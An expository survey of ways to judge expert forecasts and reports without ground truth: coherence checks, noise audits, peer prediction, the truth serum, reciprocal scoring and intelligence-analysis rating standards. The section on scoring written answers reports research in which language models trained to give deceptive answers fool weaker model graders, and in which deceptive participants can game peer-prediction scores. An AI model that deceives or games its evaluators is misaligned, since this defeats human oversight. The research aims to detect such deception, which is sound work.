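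The conditional check did much better than the exam, and it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because the other answers imply a 25% chance that both events happen.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve one model's forecasts by adjusting them to be more consistent with one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters therefore doesn't mean that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate.

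Later work has found an even closer link across models. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 14 overlapping events such as "between these two values" and "not above this one". The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score correlated at 0.91. The models differed far more in coherence, with guaranteed profits ranging from 0.002 to 0.199, than in accuracy, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

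The most coherent model still contradicted itself when it answered the 14 questions separately. It gave the same answer to a question on all five attempts 95% of the time, but those stable answers were inconsistent with one another. The incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one prompt, so a coherence score means little unless the questions are asked separately. This applies to human experts too, because the author of a report sees all its forecasts together and can make the numbers consistent without learning anything about the world.

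Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved coherence and accuracy together by training a second language model to read a forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and reconcile the answers. Coherence violations fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The training also rewarded accuracy on past questions, so the accuracy gain can't be attributed to coherence alone. When a language model without this training reconciled the answers, the forecasts became perfectly coherent but about 4% less accurate.

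### The same case twice

Experts often judge the same case differently the second time. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describe a survey in which surgeons judged 19 test cases on two occasions. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. Collins cites a study in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.63.

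Stability alone is a poor goal, because a doctor who tells every patient that the risk is 30% is perfectly stable. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, therefore proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's answers vary between cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the case is the same. This sense of "discrimination" is weaker than the one used for Brier scores because it ignores outcomes.

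Suppose two urologists each estimate the chance that cancer will spread in each of three patients, and then repeat their estimates later. The first says 10% and 14% for one patient, 30% and 34% for another, and 50% and 54% for the last. For the same patients, the second says 20% and 32%, 26% and 38%, and 32% and 44%. In one common way of computing the index, discrimination is the variance of the patients' average estimates multiplied by the number of repeats, and inconsistency is the average variance between repeat estimates for the same patient.

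| | Average estimates | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First urologist | 12, 32, 52 | 2 × 400 = 800 | 8 | 100 |
| Second urologist | 26, 32, 38 | 2 × 36 = 72 | 72 | 1 |

Someone picking numbers at random typically scores near 1. The first urologist is clearly responding to something about the patients, though the index can't show whether that something matters.

The evidence for the index is mixed. In two studies, Weiss and Shanteau found that it distinguished experts from nonexperts. In realistic simulations of air traffic control, controllers with higher scores made fewer errors such as letting aircraft get too close, which is better evidence because it is based on performance rather than job titles. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no significant difference in scores among qualified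 pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The scores were also unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps the index failed to detect the pilots' expertise, or perhaps flying experience does little to improve this kind of rating.

Repeating a case is also harder with written judgments than with quick ratings, because people remember what they wrote. A long wait, like the one in the cardiac arrest study, gives them time to forget, but a specialist may also change their mind in that time for a good reason, such as a new trial.

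### The same case, different judges

A noise audit measures disagreement between people who are supposed to be interchangeable. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, which defines noise as unwanted variability in judgments. In an audit, an organization gives the same case to many of its professionals, who judge it independently, and then compares every pair of answers. Sibony warns in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that if the boss speaks first, everyone else's answers drift toward the boss's, which hides the noise.

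The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. For each pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership, an industry website, gives the example of quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same customer, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference was also 55% for the underwriters, and 43% for staff who settle claims. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected, their median answer was 10%.

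Some of this variation comes from people whose judgments are generally higher or lower than their colleagues', and some from people who react differently to particular cases. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) separated these two sources in the sentences that 208 US federal judges gave the same 16 invented offenders. The facts of the case explained 45% of the variance in prison terms, and the judges' general severity explained 21%. Another 23% came from judges giving different weight to particular facts, above all whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud.

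The federal judges had only seven facts about each offender and nothing at stake. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) examines a more realistic test, a Polish exam for early-career judges. Each of 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of over 100 pages, choose a sentence and justify it at length, knowing that the result would affect their career. Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that for the same offender, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Having to write out their reasons did not bring the candidates to the same conclusion.

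### Consistent and wrong

If two doctors give a patient incompatible diagnoses, at least one is wrong, as Sibony points out. When the judgments are numbers, the disagreement also sets a minimum on their average error. Whatever the correct premium was for the insurance customer, the two quotes missed it by at least $3,600 on average, which is half the difference between them. This argument applies only when there is a single correct answer. It doesn't show that any of the Polish candidates was mistaken about a fact, although it is plainly unfair if an offender's freedom depends on who hears the case. It also doesn't show an error when urologists differ only over how to weigh side effects.

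Agreement sets no maximum on the error. If both underwriters had quoted $13,100, the correct premium could still have been $25,000.

A judge who applies a false rule consistently can pass every test in this section. Suppose an intensive care specialist believes that a certain clinical sign rules out recovery, and gives every patient with the sign a 0% chance of waking and everyone else 40%. These forecasts are coherent. They also differ between patients but never change when the same patient comes up again, so the CWS index is infinite. Suppose, however, that the sign means nothing and every patient really has a 20% chance. The specialist is then always wrong by 20 percentage points and gets an average Brier score of 0.20. A colleague who wavers at random between 10% and 30% would score very poorly on the index but get a better average Brier score of 0.17.

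A noise audit would not expose the false rule if the whole panel had learned it at the same medical school. Agreement is good evidence that a judgment is right only when the experts tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three doctors are each right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will all agree on 52% of patients, and when they do, they will be right more than 98% of the time. If they share all their mistakes, they will agree on every patient but be right only 80% of the time, the same as one doctor alone.

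Adding a doctor from a different school might make the panel more accurate, but would also make the panel look noisier. A hospital that judged its panels by how much their members agreed would have a reason to leave that doctor out, and paying doctors for agreeing with one another could give that doctor a reason to go along with the rest.

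## Scoring experts by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction methods score an expert's report by its statistical relation to other experts' reports, without using ground truth. They aim to reward experts without encouraging them to conform, so they try to choose a relation that doesn't let anyone raise their score by hiding what they think.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a government office asks two reviewers to say, separately, whether each policy brief is sound or flawed. Half the briefs are strong. A reviewer finds a strong brief sound 85% of the time and a weak one sound 45% of the time, so each reviewer finds 65% of all briefs sound. These numbers come from an example about product ratings in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004).

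A reviewer who finds a brief flawed should think it is probably weak. But there is still a 54% chance that the other reviewer will find it sound, so a reviewer who wants to agree should write "sound". Over many briefs, a reviewer who always writes "sound" matches an honest colleague 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for an honest reviewer. If both always write "sound", they match every time, but the office learns nothing about which briefs are weak.

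### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues propose turning each report into a forecast of the other reviewer's report. If a reviewer writes "sound", the office calculates a 71% chance that the other reviewer will also write "sound". If the reviewer writes "flawed", that chance is 54%. The office then scores the forecast against what the other reviewer wrote, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

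For the reviewer who found the brief flawed, the real chance is 54%. An honest report gets an expected Brier score of 0.249, and a false one gets 0.280, which is worse. The reviewer doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but only to trust that the office will do it properly and that the other reviewer will be honest. The office can also multiply all the payments by the same factor to make careful reading worth the effort, without weakening the incentive to be honest.

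The method's weak point is that it relies on a common prior, so the office and the reviewers must all accept the same starting figures, here 50%, 85% and 45%. Suppose one reviewer instead believes that 90% of briefs are strong. After finding a flaw, this reviewer would still put the chance that the other one writes "sound" at 73%. That is closer to the 71% assigned to a report of "sound" than to the 54% assigned to "flawed", so the reviewer would expect to score better by lying.

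Honesty is an equilibrium in this scheme, meaning that no reviewer can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But there are other equilibria in which the reports contain no information. If both reviewers always write "sound", the office forecasts a 71% chance of "sound" each time, that outcome always occurs, and each reviewer gets a Brier score of 0.083. Careful, honest reviewers average about 0.22, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

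Later designs deal with this by comparing answers across several questions. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called correlated agreement. A reviewer gains a point for matching a colleague on the same brief, and loses a point if that same answer matches the colleague's answer on a different brief. Honest reviewers match 62.5% of the time on the same brief and 54.5% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.08 points per comparison. Reviewers who always write "sound" match equally often in both cases, so they average zero.

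Another design, the peer truth serum, pays more for agreement on rarer answers. Honest reviewers earn the most on average, but Zhang and colleagues point out that people often care about something other than the average, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. In the example, agreeing on "flawed" would earn the top payment. An honest reviewer gets it on 16% of briefs, while one who always writes "flawed" gets it on 35%, so the honest reviewer is at a disadvantage if only the top payment counts toward a bonus. Zhang and colleagues' own mechanism fixes in advance how many times each answer may appear and randomly flips any surplus answers, so nobody can gain by overusing the popular one. With two possible answers, it makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, provided that the reviewers' impressions are positively correlated.

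These designs need more than one question. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, studied payment rules that pay zero on average for unrelated reports and never reward anyone for distorting a report, however the two people's impressions relate to each other. They proved that no useful rule of this kind exists when the number of shared questions is fixed at three or fewer, but four are enough for yes-or-no answers. If the number of questions can vary, a rule can use fewer than three on average. Correlated agreement needs only two because it assumes the organizer already knows which answers tend to go together. A single estimate about missiles in Cuba gives an evaluator only one question, so the evaluator has to know more at the start or ask the analysts for more than their answers.

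### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, takes the second route. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how many people will give each answer. The answer then earns an information score:

log (actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose that 30% of a large panel of specialists say a patient could recover, but all of them had predicted that only 20% would say so. Those who gave this answer score log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70% score log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, because everyone expected 80% to give their answer. A separate score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately, so they have a reason to take the predictions seriously.

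An answer scores high if it is more common than people expected, even if few people give it. This favors honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. In the example of the briefs, a reviewer who finds a flaw expects 46% of other reviewers to find one, while a reviewer who doesn't expects only 29%. A reviewer who has found a flaw should therefore expect the panel as a whole to underestimate how many others have too. That reviewer would have lied if the office had paid for agreement, but under this scoring, with a large panel, can expect 0.15 for writing "flawed" and −0.19 for writing "sound".

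The organizer no longer needs to know the starting figures, although the respondents must still all hold the same ones. Reviewers also no longer benefit from agreeing to say "sound". If everyone gives and predicts that answer, the score is log(1/1), which is zero, while honest reviewers average about 0.08.

Researchers can test the honesty part directly by asking people about things that don't exist. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said which items they recognized from lists of things such as brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. Claiming to recognize invented items heavily reduced people's scores, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence about honesty, but people already know whether they recognize a brand, whereas a specialist can give an honest diagnosis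 that is wrong.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method for forecasts in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each forecaster for being close to the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

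Experts scored on how well they predict one another might not expect the others to report careful estimates. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modeling and arrive at 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium. Karger and colleagues show that only the last one remains an equilibrium if Anna always works hard, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer. That last belief is a strong assumption for a question like this one, where careful people can build very different models.

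To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring forecasters to contribute visibly to their team's discussions and having outside judges grade their written reasons. To prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating their forecasts, they suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

They also give a mathematical model in which a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. The best forecast to submit is then a weighted average:

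f = (αT + πO) / (α + π)

Here T is the forecaster's own best estimate, O is what the forecaster expects the others to say, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. If everyone has independent and unbiased evidence, and nobody knows anything else about the question, T equals O and people submit what they believe. Otherwise the prize moves their submissions toward O. A forecaster who expects 400,000 deaths, thinks the others will say 280,000, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right should submit 310,000.

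Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would soon have known answers. In early June 2021, they asked online participants ten questions about 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, and another to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions, with prizes for being closest to the outcomes.

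The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations relative to the control group's average. Lower is better. "Full range" covers five points in each person's probability distribution, and "central forecast" covers only the middle one.

| Prize for | People | Central forecast | Full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
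| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Nothing (random draw) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Matching the outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecast, the two groups with accuracy prizes were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat the control group. On the full range, people who aimed at the real outcomes did slightly better, a difference that would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

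This shows that people work about as hard to predict a good panel's forecasts as to predict actual outcomes. It doesn't test a closed circle of forecasters who all predict one another, because the superforecasters could win a prize for matching what happened. The questions were also four weeks from an answer, and the panel could look up a recent figure and start from there.

In the second study, the forecasters did predict one another. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of accomplished forecasters, 22 people in the final sample, to estimate how many Americans COVID-19 would kill under various policies. Nobody would ever observe most of these policies' effects. Ordinary conditional forecasts don't isolate the effects either, because a government is more likely to require masks when deaths are rising. A forecaster could therefore expect more deaths with a mask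 rule while believing that masks save lives. The traffic charge raises the same problem, since a council is more likely to adopt it if traffic is getting worse. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. They then subtracted the forecast for each policy from the forecast with no new policy to estimate the policy's effect.

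The forecasters spent two weeks on eleven policies and two combinations of policies, working alone for the first four days. Their pay depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's medians. The two teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Their combined forecasts ranked a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, with over 40,000 lives saved, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine last for that year.

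The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a later study of 114 regions in Europe also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones. That is fair, but it also means the later studies can't confirm the ranking.

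The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked against actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters may still have ranked the policies correctly, but the agreement between the teams can't show that they did, because they were reading the same epidemiological models and news and were paid for agreeing. In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the difference at about 15% on average.

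### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between superforecasters and subject experts that included forecasts about catastrophes by 2100. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on such questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants went through four stages of discussion, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the design also encouraged them to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

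On the 38 questions that have since resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. This supports reciprocal scoring, because a forecaster who predicts the median well is predicting something more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. Individual superforecasters and experts were also far more accurate than educated members of the public. But they did not beat a rule that extended current trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

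Superforecasters and experts often erred in the same direction. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Having each group predict the other's forecasts would not have exposed these errors.

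Suppose a forecaster had given AI a 60% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, when the superforecasters said 2.3%. AI did reach that level, so this forecaster's Brier score would be 0.16, and someone who copied the superforecasters would get 0.95 (lower is better). If the score were instead the squared distance from the superforecasters' figure, the forecaster would get 0.33 and the copier would get 0, even though the forecaster was more accurate.

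### Scoring written answers

All these methods need answers that an organizer can count or average. Two urologists' letters about the same patient will never match word for word, but a language model can estimate how much one letter helps to predict the other. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score answer A by

log P(answer B given answer A) − log P(answer B)

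where P is the probability that a language model gives to the text of answer B. If reading A raises that probability from 2% to 3%, A scores 0.41, the same logarithm as in the truth serum example. Qiu and colleagues' reasoning is that a well-informed answer helps to predict a poorly informed one more than the other way round. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip.

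Researchers tested peer prediction on language models' answers to some 37,000 questions from 85 fields, using the correct answers only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained a model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The model that made the predictions was about one-sixtieth the size of the model being trained.

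Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with the usual alternative, in which a language model reads an answer and grades it. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the grader, the grades were worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. They explain that a weak model can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more than it would a stronger model's.

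The link between scores and accuracy varied widely by subject. Across fields of mathematics, average scores and average accuracy correlated at 0.80, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 at best, and it fell to −0.16 with the largest predicting model. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, as Qiu and colleagues note, but that doesn't explain a negative one.

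The method can also reward deception when enough participants are deceptive. With four participants and a predicting model about as large as they were, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller predicting model, honest participants usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether writers could raise such scores without adding anything useful. Rewriting a text without consulting new evidence cannot increase the information it carries about another text, a result called the data-processing inequality, so it could not raise a score that measured this information exactly. The actual scores, however, are a language model's estimates. If its average estimates are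 never off by more than ε, rewriting can raise the average score by at most 2ε, but nobody knows in advance how large ε is for a cleverly rewritten text.

Their best method splits a reference text into separate statements and asks a language model whether the text under evaluation supports each one. It then subtracts the text's support for statements from a reference on an unrelated task, much as correlated agreement subtracts matches between different briefs. In a urologist's letter, "please call with any questions" would add nothing to the score because it fits every patient's letter equally well. The score would rise for a remark about this patient's scan if the other urologist had noticed the same thing.

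Xu and colleagues tested the new method and four language-model judges on reviews of papers and essays, summaries, and answers to questions. They padded the texts with empty sentences, rephrased them, and made their claims more hedged or more extreme. These changes significantly raised the judges' grades in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, and the new method's scores in none. They also removed information from the texts, which should lower the score. The new method failed to detect the loss in 3 of 37 tests, and the judges failed in 4 to 10. The method's three failures all involved fluent texts written from very little information, such as a news story's opening lines. Some judges graded such texts above the originals.

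The judges matched human ratings much better than the new method did. Their correlations with those ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 across four datasets, against 0.20 to 0.47 for the new method, and were higher in 15 of 16 comparisons. For an office that wants to know which of last year's briefs its readers would like, a judge is probably the better choice. If the office announces that next year's pay will depend on the score, the new method looks safer. Only two of the seven datasets used another reviewer's text as the reference, and the other five used reference texts that served as ground truth, so there is less evidence for cases where nobody has a trustworthy text to compare with.

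### Shared errors and private knowledge

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward whatever experts have in common, including mistakes, and discourage experts from reporting what only they know. Researchers in this field call a scheme "truthful" if people score best by reporting what they think. If every intensive care specialist has learned the same false rule about a clinical sign, a truthful scheme will collect honest reports of that rule. A specialist who has discovered that the sign means nothing will usually score worse than the rest.

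Experts can score well without sharing a belief. Suppose half the briefs are longer than ten pages, and both reviewers write "sound" for the long ones and "flawed" for the short ones. Their answers always match on the same brief and match half the time on different ones, so correlated agreement gives them 0.50 points per comparison, compared with 0.08 for honest reading. The scheme stops people from giving the same answer to everything, but not from coordinating on an obvious feature that has little to do with quality.

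One reply is that the truth serum can favor a minority. Suppose 90% of specialists call a certain kind of scan clear when there is no tumor and 60% do when there is one, so most say "clear" either way. Those who know these rates but aren't sure about the patient will predict that between 60% and 90% of their colleagues will say "clear". If there is a tumor, only 60% will, so the correct answer, "tumor", will be more common than predicted. This works because the tumor changes what some specialists see. If a false rule makes them all overlook it, their answers and predictions will be the same whether or not the tumor is there, and no formula can use them to determine which is the case.

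Karger and colleagues address the concern that peers may be biased by choosing forecasters with strong records, which makes it risky for any forecaster to bet that the others are wrong. Those records are a good reason to trust the panel on questions similar to the ones it has forecast well before. They are a much weaker reason when the subject changes quickly, as the tournament's AI forecasts show.

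The proposed solution to the problem of private knowledge is to use large teams that share information freely. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article in a language that few people read, and each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. But this assumes that the 50 chances are independent. If nobody on the other team reads the language, they will all miss it, and adding more people like them won't help. Larger teams also won't help an intelligence officer with a secret source, because the rules forbid sharing what the source has said.

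Organizers can ask each forecaster for two numbers, their own estimate and a prediction of what the others will say, and pay only for the prediction. A forecaster with secret information can then use it in the estimate without losing money. But forecasters aren't rewarded for accurate estimates, so organizers have to rely on their conscience or wait for the outcome.

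## Quality of reasoning as judged by human readers

An expert who is right when colleagues are wrong may score poorly under peer prediction, but could still convince a careful reader by explaining the colleagues' mistake. Quality of reasoning is how well an expert's stated reasons support the conclusion. A reader can judge it from a single report, without waiting for the outcome or collecting other experts' answers. However, readers may misjudge the reasoning, and well-reasoned conclusions may not be true more often than others.

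### Reasoning, truth and writing

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, which differs from the validity of a measurement. Suppose the policy adviser writes that a rush-hour charge always reduces traffic, that the council is introducing one, and that traffic will therefore fall. The argument is valid, but "always" probably makes the first premise false. If another adviser predicts that traffic will fall because the mayor is popular, and it does fall, that adviser was right by luck.

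Most expert arguments are not valid in this strict sense, because their evidence only makes the conclusion more likely. Readers have to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the author has dealt with opposing evidence. They may disagree because they know different things. A reader who has heard of a city where such a charge failed will mark the adviser down, while a reader who hasn't may see nothing wrong.

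Quality of writing is different from quality of reasoning. Clear prose makes a gap in an argument easier to spot, but readers can also miss a gap because the prose is fluent.

### Directive 203 and its rating scale

US intelligence agencies grade their analyses against official standards that Congress called for in 2004, because the agencies had failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, responded with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft" standards.

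| Standard | What analysts should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely the main judgments are, and explain why they are uncertain |
| 3. Assumptions | Separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgments |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
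| 5. Relevance | Address what the analysis means for its readers |
| 6. Argument | Support a clear main message with evidence and coherent reasoning |
| 7. Change | Explain how the judgments differ from earlier ones, or that they don't |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible with the information available |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps and other images where they help |

The uncertainty standard uses the kind of fixed vocabulary that Kent's "poets" resisted. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts also may not put an event's likelihood and a confidence label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence, since readers could confuse the two.

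Of the nine standards, those on argument, alternatives and assumptions clearly concern reasoning, while those on relevance and visuals concern whether a report is useful and easy to take in. The accuracy standard requires analysts to do their best with the information they have and not to avoid hard questions for fear of being wrong. It does not require them to be right, so if Kent is correct about the Cuban estimate, the analysts who wrote it could have met this standard and still missed the missiles.

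The nine standards seem unchanged since 2015. Later amendments gave more independence to the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias and political pressure, and required annual training. The last known amendment is from June 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no amendment in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the list also omits the 2023 amendment.

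ODNI's reviewers apply the standards using a 26-page set of scoring criteria called the Rating Scale. ODNI does not appear to have published it, but Tim van Gelder of SWARM, a University of Melbourne research project on reasoning, has described it. Reviewers rate a report on each standard and add comments. The ratings are poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3), except for accuracy, which is rated "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". These three labels seem to describe how an analyst stated a judgment, not whether it came true. Two reviewers assess each report and agree on the ratings, and a third checks them.

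Agencies also run their own reviews, with varying success. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023), the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centers had held the required review boards, but US Cyber Command, which was not required to hold them, had held none since March 2020. New analysts at all four went without training in the standards during the pandemic.

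### Whether graders agree

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) identify three assumptions behind the scheme: that different reviewers apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Tetlock and Mellers had criticized the last assumption as a "massive institutional bet". Marcoci and colleagues left that assumption for later work and tested whether graders agree with one another and with experts.

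The study used reports written during trials of SWARM's online platform. Each report answered a puzzle that imitated an intelligence problem but supplied all the information needed to solve it. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students had about half an hour to study a shortened Rating Scale and then scored 27 reports, with three students to a report. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The three raters' agreement was 0.29, and the students' scores also correlated with expert ratings at only 0.29.

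In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups, scoring a practice report and settling their differences. They then scored 13 of the original reports individually. Agreement and the correlation with the experts both rose to 0.61. On a 24-point scale, the average gap between two people scoring the same report fell from 5.6 points to 4.1.

Practice probably helped, but these results exaggerate how much. Marcoci and colleagues picked the 13 reports on which raters agreed least the first time, and unusually low agreement tends to rise on a second try even if nothing has changed. The students who scored a given report had also practiced together, so habits they picked up from one another would look like agreement about the report. The sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for agreement ran from −0.10 to 0.89. The "experts" were members of the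 research team, who knew the puzzles very well and may have been rewarding correct answers. Even after practice, the students still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the logic of the argument, which matter more than the charts.

SWARM then ran a larger test. Fifteen people with experience marking essays trained together for two hours, and each scored the same 64 reports over four days. Agreement between individual raters was poor, at 0.37, but the average of several raters' scores was much more reliable.

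The reason is that individual quirks tend to cancel out. Let T be the variance in scores that comes from differences between reports, and N the variance that comes from raters' individual errors. The reliability of one rater is then R = T / (T + N). If the errors are independent, averaging k raters divides N by k, and a little algebra gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k raters = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

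If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, the Spearman-Brown formula gives three raters a combined reliability of 1.20/1.80, or 0.67. With the 0.37 for one rater, the formula gives a value close to the test result.

| Raters averaged | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Dropping the standard on visuals raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters. An agency that wants consistent ratings might therefore do better to remove a bad standard than to hire more raters.

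Averaging raters' scores does not remove preferences that all the raters share. Suppose the variance in one rater's scores is 10, of which 2 comes from the quality of the reasoning, 2 from a shared preference for long reports, and 6 from individual quirks, and that length is unrelated to quality. Averaging three raters instead of using one raises reliability from 0.40 to 0.67 and the correlation with actual quality from 0.45 to 0.58. Adding more raters can never raise that correlation above 0.71, because the preference for length remains in the average.

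ODNI's procedure also differs from the one in the test because its two reviewers discuss and agree on a rating. The figures for independent raters therefore don't directly apply to it. Discussion may correct an oversight, but it may also lead one reviewer to defer to the more confident one.

### Box-ticking and counting flaws

After scoring the 64 reports, the fifteen raters discussed the Rating Scale for three hours. Several felt that it rewarded the appearance of good reasoning. An author could earn points for putting "assumptions" under a separate heading, even badly chosen ones. One rater complained that an author who gave a probability without explaining it would get "fair", while an author who tried to explain it but made a mistake could score lower. Another pointed out that a report could score very well for its clear message without answering the question.

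Van Gelder thinks this kind of box-ticking is especially tempting for a tired or bored reviewer. To check that an analyst has properly separated facts from assumptions, a reviewer has to identify the assumptions, which can be as hard as writing the report. It is much easier to check that the word "assume" appears now and then.

The standards also overlap. Analysts often argue that one explanation fits the evidence better than its rivals, which they can't do well without considering alternatives. A report that ignores alternatives may therefore lose points under both "alternatives" and "argument" for a single failing. The standard on sources also covers data and methods, so a reviewer has no obvious way to grade an author who describes the sources carefully but never mentions the method.

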